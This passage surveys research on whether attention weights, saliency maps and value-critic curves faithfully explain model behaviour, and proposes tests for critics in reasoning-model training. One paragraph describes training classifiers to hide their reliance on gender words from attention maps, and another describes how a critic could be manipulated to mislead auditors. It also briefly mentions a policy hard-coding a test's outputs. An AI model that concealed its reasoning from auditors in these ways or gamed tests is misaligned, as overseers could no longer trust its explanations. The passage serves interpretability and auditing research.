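Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the second test. The average IMDb review has 179 words, and the classifier combines 179 weights into a single score, so it is no surprise that other weights give the same score. The algebra supports this objection, since the score is Σ αₜ(θ·hₜ) plus a constant, where θ is the final layer's weight vector. Only two equations constrain the 179 weights, one for their sum and one for the score, which leaves at least 177 independent ways to adjust them without changing the prediction.

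Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had edited the attention weights separately for each text, without training an attention layer to produce them. In their view, alternative weights are a serious rival only if one trained model produces them across the whole data set. Even then, a second explanation need not make the first one false.

They therefore trained such a rival, using a loss that rewarded predictions close to the original model's and attention weights far from the original's. On IMDb, the rival scored 0.906 on F1, a measure of classification accuracy, compared with 0.902 for the original. Its attention weights differed from the original's by 0.405 on average, out of a maximum of about 0.69. Rival explanations therefore exist even under the stricter rule, although they were less extreme than the hand-edited ones.

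To test whether the original weights were still better in some way, Wiegreffe and Pinter transferred each set to a simple network that processes every word in isolation. They kept the weights fixed, trained the rest of the network and measured its F1.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Single review sentences | Full IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
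| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained rival | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were best or nearly best on every task, while the rival's weights did worse than equal weights on both kinds of film review. The BiLSTM's attention had clearly picked out words that help with the task. But this doesn't show that the BiLSTM relied on those words, because a word can be useful to a simple network and redundant for a larger one. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves say the rivals should make researchers wary of treating attention as the only faithful account.

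### What a critic's loss fixes

Training constrains attention weights only loosely because the loss depends only on the prediction. A critic's estimates are its predictions, and at each prefix only the true value minimises the expected loss, so two perfect critics of the same policy must give the same estimates. The argument from alternative explanations therefore applies to imperfect critics, but not to the true value they are trained to estimate.

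This holds only for prefixes that the policy can reach and for a fixed sampling procedure. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, points out that rollout averages are unbiased only for the sampling procedure that produced them. Sampling the same policy at a lower temperature can change the true value at a given prefix.

A unique curve doesn't make reading (b) unique either, because two critics can compute identical estimates from different tokens. For example, one might respond to a boxed answer and the other to a phrase that always accompanies it. Attributing the estimate to tokens is then as open to rival explanations as attention was.

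With imperfect critics, even the curve has rivals. Suppose a solution has three steps, and two critics estimate its value at four points.

| | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | Steps by size of rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Critic A | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Critic B | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 3, 2, 1 |

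Critic A's estimates are 0.05 too high at the two middle points and critic B's are 0.05 too low, so both have a mean squared error of 0.00125. But A ranks the steps correctly and B reverses the order. The expected training loss would be 0.2131 for both critics and only 0.6 per cent lower, at 0.2118, for a perfect one, so nobody could tell from the loss which ranking to trust.

More generally, if every estimate is within ε of the true value, an estimated change can be wrong by up to 2ε, and the difference between two changes by up to 4ε. With ε = 0.05, a critic is certain to rank two steps correctly only if their true changes differ by more than 0.20. A drop from nearly 1 to nearly 0 would easily exceed that margin, but most steps change the value far less. In Liang and colleagues' audit, the ordinary critic's typical error near the end of a response was also far larger than 0.05.

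Wiegreffe and Pinter's stricter rule doesn't protect such critics, because normal training with different random seeds is known to produce critics with different errors. A researcher could also copy the rival experiment by training a second critic on the same outcomes, with an added reward for value changes unlike the first critic's. If the second critic predicted new outcomes equally well but ranked the steps differently, the outcomes alone would give no reason to prefer either ranking. Accurate critics would leave less room for disagreement, since two critics within ε of the truth can't differ by more than 2ε at any prefix.

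### Erasing weights and hiding them

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set attention weights to zero in trained text classifiers, rescaled the rest and checked whether the decision changed. In models that attended to whole sentences, neither zeroing the largest weight nor zeroing a random one changed the decision for 84 to 90 per cent of texts, depending on the data set. Several sentences often contained enough evidence for the same decision.

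They then erased weights in order, starting with the largest, until the decision changed. A better ranking should need fewer erasures. For every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the texts where ranking by gradients needed fewer erasures outnumbered those where ranking by attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. In models without such mixing, attention generally did as well as gradients or better, which supports Jain and Wallace's suspicion about the BiLSTM.

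This test would suit value curves. A researcher could rank the steps of a response by the size of the estimated change, remove them from the top until the policy's answer changes, and compare the number removed with the number for a random ranking. Serrano and Smith note that their method needs no correct labels, so the test would work on wrong answers too. Repetition would cause the same difficulty as it did with sentences, because removing a product does little if the policy has written it twice. The researcher would have to remove the content everywhere it appears, as Macar and colleagues did.

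Models can also be trained to put little attention on inputs they rely on. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained classifiers to tell physicians from surgeons in short biographies, using data in which gender helped to predict the profession. They added a penalty of −λ·ln(1 − m) to the loss, where m is the total attention on words that reveal gender. In a BiLSTM, that attention fell from 50.3 to 0.08 per cent while accuracy stayed at 96.4 per cent. A model that never saw the gender words reached only 93.3 per cent, so the manipulated model was still using them. The same method worked on BERT, an early transformer.

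Three graduate students then looked at heat maps from the BiLSTMs and judged that gender had influenced 66 per cent of the original model's predictions and none of the manipulated model's. The manipulated model could pass information about gender to neighbouring words before the attention layer. On a related task of identifying gender, the BiLSTM still classified over 99 per cent of texts correctly after the researchers set its remaining attention on the gender words to zero.

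A critic would be even easier to manipulate. Pruthi and colleagues had to keep the classifier accurate while they changed its attention, but a finished policy doesn't use its critic. A developer could train a new critic with a penalty for changing its estimate at certain steps, without changing what the policy writes. The deception would be easier to expose, though, because an auditor who can run the policy can compare the critic's estimates with rollouts. Attention weights have no comparable standard. Rollouts scored only for success would still miss some steps, such as a decision to hard-code a test's expected outputs.

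### Attention in reasoning models

The 2019 papers didn't settle whether attention explains a model's predictions. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), a mathematical study, notes that both sides had relied mainly on experiments. It also reviews work arguing that the answer depends on the task. Researchers studying reasoning models have since returned to attention, often using interventions to check it.

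Besides resampling sentences, Bogdan and colleagues looked for attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. For each head, they averaged the attention that every sentence received from sentences at least four places later. They computed the kurtosis of these averages, which is high when a few sentences get far more attention than the rest, and called the heads with the highest kurtosis receiver heads. Each head's kurtosis was fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.67 between two halves of the problems. Receiver heads attended most to plans, expressions of doubt and self-checks, and little to calculations.

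Sentences that these heads attended to also tended to have larger effects on later sentences when the researchers resampled them, but the average correlation was only 0.22. Bogdan and colleagues warn that a sentence's position affects its score. They also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how the probabilities of later tokens changed. These changes correlated with the resampling effects at 0.20, or at 0.34 for sentences fewer than five places apart. Attention and resampling agree more than chance would predict, but not closely enough for one to replace the other.

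To test whether the heads themselves matter, they switched off 512 of the model's 1,920 heads. Accuracy on 32 problems fell from 64.1 to 27.7 per cent when they chose receiver heads, and to 37.3 per cent when they chose other heads, mostly from the same layers. When they switched off 256 heads, the difference between receiver heads and other heads was only about four points. The larger experiment suggests that receiver heads contribute more to reasoning than average heads. It doesn't show that the model relies on the particular sentences receiver heads focus on, because switching off a head removes everything it does.

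Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, average the attention that each token receives from later ones, using only the heads that attend furthest back. Tokens with high averages, which they call anchors, often occur in definitions or intermediate results. On 70 mathematics problems, the team replaced a token with another likely candidate and let the model continue. In 87 per cent of trials, the new text differed more from the original after a change at a high-attention position than after one at a low-attention position. This is evidence that the later text relies on high-attention tokens, though not necessarily that the answer does. Part of the difference may also arise because the model has a real choice at some positions and little at others. Swapping a word in the middle of a stock phrase, for example, often changes only the wording.

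### Tracing a flow to the answer

An overlapping team extended this idea to chains of attention. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, introduce FlowTracer, which treats a response as a network of tokens. The link from token i to a later token k has a weight Wᵢₖ, the average attention that k gives to i in the model's middle layers. Much of this attention leads to text that never affects the answer, so FlowTracer first computes how strongly each token connects to the answer, directly or through other tokens:

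h(i) = Σ Wᵢₖ·h(k), summed over all later tokens k

with h fixed at 1 for an end point attached to the answer. It then rescales each link to

W′ᵢₖ = Wᵢₖ·h(k) / h(i)

The rescaled links out of a token add up to 1. Suppose a token has a link of 0.6 to some filler with h = 0.1 and a link of 0.2 to an equation with h = 0.9. The token's h is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.24. A quarter of its flow goes to the filler and three quarters to the equation, although the filler attended to the token three times as strongly as the equation did. FlowTracer sends one unit of flow from the question through these links and scores each token by how much passes through it.

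In principle, this measure avoids two weaknesses of value curves. It comes from the policy's own computation, so it needs no separate critic. It also has no factor of 1 − p, so a product that the policy was almost certain to write can still score high if later tokens attend to it strongly.

Dong and colleagues tested the scores on 500 school mathematics problems with a 4-billion-parameter model. They cut each response at a random point, blocked attention to 20 per cent of the earlier tokens and let the model write the rest again.

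| Blocked tokens | Final answer changed | Answer switched between right and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Highest flow | 45.9% | 14.9% |
| Random | 29.5% | 4.5% |
| Lowest flow | 14.9% | 0.5% |

The flow scores therefore predict which tokens the policy needs, at least as a group. But blocking a fifth of the tokens puts the model in a situation that didn't occur in training. In one example, the model had correctly calculated that 84 pages of a book were left. With the high-flow tokens blocked, it rambled, claimed that 120 pages were left and gave 120 as the answer. This breakdown shows that the blocked tokens mattered together, but it doesn't show what each one contributed.

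High-flow tokens are often punctuation marks, line breaks, or recurring variable names and operators. The model probably isn't relying on a comma for its meaning. Dong and colleagues think these tokens collect information from the preceding text and pass it on, much as the BiLSTM's hidden states mixed neighbouring words. A high score on a comma may therefore reflect reliance on the clause before it, which a test that deleted only the comma could miss.

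### Whether better training shows a faithful map

FlowTracer is mainly meant for assigning credit. GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit or blame, and FlowTracer multiplies this by 1.5 for the 40 per cent of tokens with the highest flow. For an 8-billion-parameter model with responses of up to about 1,000 tokens, this raised the average score on five sets of mathematics problems from 39.4 to 43.4. Choosing the tokens by raw attention gave 41.3, choosing them at random gave 39.6, and choosing those with the lowest flow gave 37.8, which is worse than no weighting.

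The choice of tokens clearly matters, so the flow scores contain something useful for training. But another of the paper's experiments is evidence against treating the higher score as proof that FlowTracer found the tokens the policy relies on. Dong and colleagues kept the same rule for choosing tokens in a 4-billion-parameter model and varied only how much extra weight the chosen tokens got.

| Weight on high-flow tokens | Average score |
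|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary GRPO) | 37.1 |
| 1.2 | 38.2 |
| 1.5 | 39.4 |
| 1.8 | 37.8 |
| 2.0 | 33.3 |
| 3.0 | 29.7 |

Every weighted run used the same method for finding important tokens, so the method was equally faithful in each, yet the results ranged from clearly better than GRPO to much worse. Weighting each token by its exact flow did worse still, at 28.7. A training score therefore depends heavily on how the recipe uses an attribution. When the researchers gave extra weight only to high-flow punctuation and other delimiters, the model scored 38.8, achieving about three quarters of the full gain. Weighting high-flow content words instead gave 37.6. Dong and colleagues don't claim that attention fully explains a model's reasoning.

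Training and explanation also require different attributions. *OPPO* (Li et al.) treats the change in true value as the ideal credit, which is almost zero for a product the policy nearly always gets right. An attribution that gave the product a high score would correctly indicate that the policy relies on it, but could make training worse by directing the update toward a step the policy has already mastered.

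## What saliency tests would ask of a critic

A saliency map shades each part of an input by how much it influenced a network's output. The simplest maps use the gradient,

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

where x is an image and S is the network's score for one class. The gradient measures how fast the score changes as each pixel changes. Other methods hide one patch of the image at a time and record how far the score falls. Nobody knows beforehand which pixels a network uses, so researchers can't simply mark a map right or wrong, and they have developed indirect tests instead. Most of these tests examine the attribution of a single output, which is reading (b), but several of them also suit value curves.

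### Scrambling the network

An explanation of a trained network should change if someone destroys what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the saliency maps before and after. Gradient maps changed a great deal, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, stayed the same. The Guided Backpropagation maps also looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, which uses no network.

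With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had scrambled several layers, although the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original ones almost at once. This method multiplies a gradient by the pixel's own value, so the object's shape remains visible regardless of the gradient.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95 per cent of them. Its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. Saliency maps made with integrated gradients still traced the outline of the digit, and the researchers warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

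A method that fails these tests can't explain what a network learned, but passing them is only weak evidence that it can, because a map can depend on the weights and still be wrong. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that random weights may make the gradients noisier, and that this noise alone could change a map.

Scrambling the weights is too easy a test for a value curve, because the estimate is v = w·h and random weights in the value head turn any curve into noise. The test is more useful for attributions. A researcher could compare a critic's token attribution scores with those from the same language model before any critic training, using an untrained value head. If both sets of scores highlight the numbers and equals signs, the critic's training on success and failure probably did not produce the pattern.

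### Removing what the map highlights

Another way to check a saliency map is to hide the pixels with the highest scores and see how far the network's accuracy falls. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, objected that the network may fail because the altered images are unlike any in its training data. They replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with an average colour, and the accuracy of a standard classifier fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. When they trained a classifier from scratch on images altered in the same way, it reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the original drop therefore came from unfamiliar images rather than lost information.

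Their own test, called remove-and-retrain, deletes the pixels that a saliency map scores highest from every training and test image, trains a new network and measures its accuracy. Accuracy should fall more when the map is better. On three collections of photographs, gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than a random ranking of pixels, and often did worse. Two methods that combine maps from 15 noisy copies of each image did much better.

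Retraining creates its own problem because the new network is not the one the map is supposed to explain. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives an example with two inputs, of which only the first contains information about the label. Suppose half of the networks rely on the first input and half on the second. An accurate map highlights whichever input its network uses. A map that always highlights the first input contains no information about the network, but it scores better because removing that input always destroys the label information.

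Song and colleagues then blurred real saliency maps. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network, yet it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons. The test appears to favour compact shapes. On photographs of birds, retrained accuracy was 71 per cent after removing half the pixels at random, but 28 per cent after removing one random rectangle of the same area. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two best methods tended to remove whole objects, so part of those methods' advantage may come from the shape of the deleted regions.

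A version for reasoning would delete the top-ranked steps from many solutions and train a new policy on the rest. The result would show which steps help train a model, but the original policy might have relied on different ones. Experiments can instead let the original policy write a replacement step and continue from there, which avoids retraining and most of the unnatural text that deletion creates.

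### What scores that add up can't reveal

Many attribution methods divide an output exactly among its inputs. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) calls a method complete if its scores add up to the output minus the average output over a set of comparison inputs. It calls a method linear if each input's score depends only on that input's effect whenever the output is a sum of separate effects. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a common way of estimating Shapley values, meet both conditions.

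Suppose someone wants to know whether a network's output responds to small changes in one input. Sensitivity is the probability of detecting the response when it exists, and specificity is the probability of correctly reporting that it doesn't. For any decision based only on a complete and linear attribution, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that in the worst case

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss also reaches 1. The proof constructs networks that behave differently near the given input but receive the same score, because their behaviour elsewhere offsets the difference.

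For example, suppose a critic's estimate depends only on the number of self-checks in a response, and is 0.5 for four checks, 0.6 for five and 0.7 for six. For a response with five checks, a complete method gives the checks a score of 0 if the average estimate over the comparison responses is 0.6. If the average is 0.9, because the critic gives much longer responses very high estimates, the score is −0.3. In both cases one more check would raise the estimate by 0.1.

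The theorem covers the worst case over a rich class of networks, so the problem may be less severe for a particular critic. But the paper's experiments suggest that it is common. On eight data sets, SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every test of whether an input mattered or which way to change it. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables of numbers, but no method clearly beat chance on images. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the network many times. They calculate that about 20,000 queries would be enough to test whether a simple network responds to any of ten pixels, with no false alarms and over 90 per cent sensitivity.

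The changes along a value curve also sum to the last estimate minus the first. Each change is the estimate after a step minus the estimate just before it, so it may not show how the estimate would differ if the step contained a different number. Finding that out requires running the critic on the altered text.

Scoring whole steps may be safer than scoring tokens. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual inputs can fail even on very simple functions if one group of inputs is correlated, but gives a positive result for scores assigned to groups.

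### Tests on language models

Deleting words also creates unnatural inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore defines scores as faithful only if they predict, within a set tolerance, the effects of certain changes, and the model's training covered changes of that kind.

Common tests may not meet the second condition. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that read both images and text, replaces words of the question with a padding token and keeps the model's written reasoning fixed. Aside from any effect of the unusual input, this measures how strongly the question supports the existing reasoning, but it does not show what the model would have written without those words.

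*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) filters its altered steps to keep them natural. On school maths problems, an altered step may differ from the original in length by at most two tokens, and its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model finds the text, may be at most 1.5 times as high. This filter can exclude the errors that matter most. For example, if a researcher calculates perplexity over an eight-token step alone, replacing a product of probability 0.98 with one of probability 0.02 multiplies the perplexity by 49^(1/8), or about 1.6, which is above the limit.

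*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores with measured effects for 116 features from a model's hidden states. It measured the effects by steering each feature, which means pushing the hidden state along it. The size of the scores correlated with the size of the effects at 0.26 to 0.28. The sign of the scores did not significantly predict the direction of the effects, although the weights of a simple linear probe did, with a correlation of 0.41. Such scores would give a reader a rough guide to which features matter, but not to whether they help or hurt.

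*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) presents a method that traces influence through the words a model has generated. The method beats a simpler one in all 40 comparisons on two data sets, by 11 per cent on average. Those comparisons score a method by altering the input, so the results depend on how the researchers alter it.

### Claims about game-playing agents

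People often use saliency maps to explain behaviour. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims across 11 papers that relied on saliency maps of game-playing agents. Forty proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experiments.

Atrey and colleagues restated such claims in a form that an experiment could refute: if certain objects are salient, then the agent has learned to recognise something specific, which leads to a specific behaviour. They then tested the claims by changing the state of the game instead of blurring pixels, so the game itself rendered every test image.

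One claim was that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels through the bricks in Breakout. The tunnel was also prominent in Greydanus and colleagues' value map. If the claim is right, a tunnel should remain salient when it moves sideways. In the experiment, its saliency weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the pattern. This is evidence against the agent having a general concept of a tunnel, though it might still aim at tunnels in the places where it usually digs them.

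Saliency maps for an agent playing Amidar, a maze game, often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues held the score constant, reset it, randomized it or made it count down. These changes harmed the agent's play to different degrees, but the saliency maps stayed much the same. Changes in saliency correlated with changes in reward at only 0.04 to 0.27. The score did matter to the agent, as its saliency suggested, but the intensity of that saliency did not indicate how much.

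Measurements over 1,000 frames of Amidar showed no consistent relation between enemies' distance from the player and their saliency, and moving the enemies had almost no effect on how salient they were. This contradicted another impression from watching the game, that enemies become more salient as they approach. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for finding hypotheses but not for confirming them. The CoinRun researchers used attribution this way, then edited the network to test the hypotheses.

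Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, tested whether one map can explain both an agent's value estimate and its choice of action. Their agents estimated the return of every action. The researchers used the chosen action's estimate to measure how good the situation was, and its advantage to measure the agent's preference for that action. They started with a fully hidden frame, revealed pixels in the order given by each map, and recorded how quickly each quantity recovered.

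The table compares occlusion, which hides a patch and records the change in the chosen action's estimate, with SARFA, which measures effects specific to the chosen action. Higher scores are better. Hidden pixels were set to black.

| Game | Value: occlusion | Value: SARFA | Advantage: occlusion | Advantage: SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 3.08 | 0.83 | 1.23 | 1.70 |
| Breakout | 3.16 | 1.97 | 0.02 | 0.53 |
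| Frostbite | 5.65 | 1.53 | 0.59 | 1.22 |
| Space Invaders | 1.01 | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.59 |

In all four games, occlusion was better for the value and SARFA was better for the advantage, even though both quantities came from the same network outputs. The inspected SARFA maps never highlighted the in-game score, whereas maps from the other methods regularly did. The score is a good sign of how well a game is going but may not help in choosing a move.

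These rankings depended on how the researchers hid the pixels. When they used random colours instead of black, random maps beat all the methods on advantage in Frostbite and Space Invaders.

Huber and colleagues also randomized the agents' weights. Randomizing the output layer barely changed the saliency maps from Greydanus and colleagues' method, apparently because the method counts changes in the scores of all actions. When it counted only changes in the chosen action's score, the maps depended much more on that layer.

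### Training a critic on shuffled rewards

Four further tests could show whether a language model's critic tracks its own policy. Published experiments cover parts of some of them, but it is unclear whether anyone has run them in full.

A shuffled-label test for a critic would train a second critic exactly like the original, but on shuffled rewards. Shuffling across all responses would break every link between text and success. Shuffling only among responses to the same prompt is more informative because it preserves the difficulty of each prompt, so the second critic can still learn about prompts but not about steps. For example, if six of eight responses to a prompt are right, the second critic still receives six rewards of 1 for that prompt, but they are assigned to responses at random, so its best estimate is 0.75 at every position.

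The researcher would then run both critics on new responses, since either may have memorized its training data. A faithful critic's estimates should track measured changes in success much better than the shuffled critic's. If both critics' estimates rise and fall in the same places, the pattern probably comes from the pretrained network or the layout of the text. If both are flat, the original critic has learned little beyond the difficulty of the prompts. If attributions give high scores to the same tokens in both critics, that would also count against the original.

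Ordinary critics might well fail the shuffled-label test, which Adebayo and colleagues ran only on image classifiers. With a fixed policy, Wang and colleagues' ordinary critics got the direction of change right about 51 per cent of the time, and a critic trained on shuffled labels should be right about 50 per cent of the time.

### Running a critic on another policy's text

The true value of a text depends on which policy continues it, so faithful critics for two different policies should sometimes give different estimates for the same text. For example, a step that leaves a difficult integral might raise a strong policy's chance of success but lower a weak policy's. The estimate from the strong policy's critic should then rise at that step, and the estimate from the weak policy's critic should fall, regardless of which policy generated the text.

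To test this, a researcher would take text from both policies, run rollouts with each policy from the same prefixes, and compare the success rates with both critics' estimates. Each critic's estimates should match its own policy's success rates better than the other policy's. If a critic's estimates match both equally well even where the two policies' success rates differ, they probably reflect the general quality of the text.

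A poor match could also arise because the critic was trained on one policy's responses and the other policy's responses differ in style. Suau's value network would similarly be wrong about an agent that had lost its key. Using two versions of a policy from the same training run would reduce this problem, provided that their success rates differ enough to measure.

The closest evidence is that GPT-5 estimated a policy's success more accurately when its prompt described that policy. This does not show whether a trained critic has learned information about the policy.

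### Replacing high-scored and low-scored steps

A researcher could also select the steps with the largest and smallest estimated changes, matched for position and length. The policy would replace each step with one that has a different meaning, then continue from there. If the curve is a good guide to reliance, replacing the high-scored steps should change the answer more often than replacing the low-scored ones. Finding no difference, or finding that a ranking by position alone did as well, would count against the critic.

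This comparison is unfair to a perfect critic in one respect, because value changes understate the effect of steps that the policy almost always writes. The researcher should therefore run the critic on the replacement S′ as well, and compare

predicted effect = v(S) − v(S′)

measured effect = V(S) − V(S′)

A faithful critic should predict an effect of about 0.71 between the right and wrong products of 17 × 24, even though its value estimates barely rise at the right product.

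The final answer alone may not show whether a model responded to a changed reasoning step. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives the example of a shopper who has 5 apples and buys 3 more, but the reasoning is edited to say 7. The model may ignore the change and continue with 8 apples, point out the mistake and correct it, or carry on with 12. The first two cases both end in 8, but the model responded to the altered step only in the second. In the first, it apparently did not need the step.

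Du and colleagues ranked steps and Shan and colleagues compared candidates, so parts of this test already exist. Both experiments used steps that the policy had sampled normally, so they would seldom have included errors that it rarely makes.

### Rewording a step

If rewording a step changes neither its meaning nor the policy's chance of success, a faithful critic's estimate should stay the same. A researcher might change "17 × 20 = 340" to "multiplying 17 by 20 gives 340" and run the critic on both versions. A large change in the estimate would count against the critic, but only if rollouts confirm that the policy's chance of success has not changed, because wording can affect a policy even when the meaning is the same to a human reader. With 256 rollouts from each version, the standard error of the difference is at most 0.044, so a true change of 0.1 would usually be visible.

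A critic that always outputs the same number passes this test, so the researcher also needs edits that look minor but change the true value, such as changing 340 to 350. *C2-Faith* (2026) provides similar edits by having a language model replace one step of a correct solution with a plausible but illogical version in the same mathematical style. The paper uses the original and altered solutions to test language models as judges of reasoning. The same pairs could test a critic if the text ended just after the altered step.

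The critic that Wu, Liu and colleagues studied lowered its estimate when the policy announced a contradiction, not at the error that caused it, which suggests that such announcements affect it strongly. Attribution methods may add biases of their own. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tests for this with models that should have learned no connection between the answer and particular words or positions. If a method still scores some words or positions higher on these models, it would probably do so on a critic too.

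### Token rewards from gradients

A method published in 2026 shows how much these tests could add. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, start from a process reward model, a network that scores each step of a solution for correctness. They want to know how much each token contributed to the score. If R(E) is the score and eᵢ is the embedding of token i, the list of numbers that represents it in the network, the token's influence is

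Iᵢ = R(E) − R(E with eᵢ replaced by e₀)

where e₀ is the embedding of a padding token. Calculating this exactly takes one extra run of the network per token, so their method, P2T, approximates all the influences at once with the gradient:

Iᵢ ≈ ∇R · (eᵢ − e₀)

Each token then receives the step's score Rₛ plus a bonus (or an extra penalty, if the score is negative) in proportion to its share of the total influence:

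Rᵢ = Rₛ + η · Rₛ · |Iᵢ| / Σ|Iⱼ|

P2T adds these rewards to the usual GRPO advantages. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 48.0 per cent on seven sets of maths problems with GRPO alone, 50.6 when every token also received its step's score, and 53.8 with P2T. P2T improved on GRPO for every model and benchmark in the main comparison. This is good evidence that the full method helps training.

The 3.2-point gain in accuracy is much weaker evidence that the scores identify the tokens that mattered. With the default η = 0.5, the bonuses in a step add up to half of one token's ordinary reward, Rₛ. In a 200-token step, a token with a fifth of all the influence receives 10 per cent more than Rₛ, and most tokens receive less than 1 per cent more. It is surprising that such small adjustments produced the gain. A comparison with random token shares would show whether the attribution was responsible,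 but Wu and colleagues did not report one.

Wu and colleagues also found that using the sign of the influence, which should distinguish helpful tokens from harmful ones, lowered the average from 53.8 to 52.6. The choice of replacement mattered more. Using an end-of-turn marker instead of the padding token gave an average of 50.3, slightly lower than with no token bonuses. They chose the padding token because it almost never occurs inside a response and so carries little meaning there. For the same reason, a response with padding in the middle is an unusual input for the reward model.

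The impossibility theorem doesn't directly cover P2T, because P2T's influences need not add up to the score. Gradients reliably predict the effect of very small changes, but replacing a whole token is a large change. Suppose the reward model turns a total z into a score with the logistic function, so that z = 4 gives 0.98. If removing a token lowers z by 6, the score falls to 0.12, a drop of 0.86. The gradient at z = 4 predicts a drop of only 0.11. P2T uses each token's share of the total influence, so an error that shrinks all influences by the same factor would cancel out, but errors that differ between tokens would not.

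*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a reporting checklist, recommends at least one randomization check and at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability. Wu and colleagues report training results instead. A direct check on a sample would take little compute, because replacing each token of a 200-token step one at a time takes 201 runs of the reward model. Even if the approximation matched the exact influences, the scores would explain how the reward model judged the step, not why the policy, a different network, wrote it.
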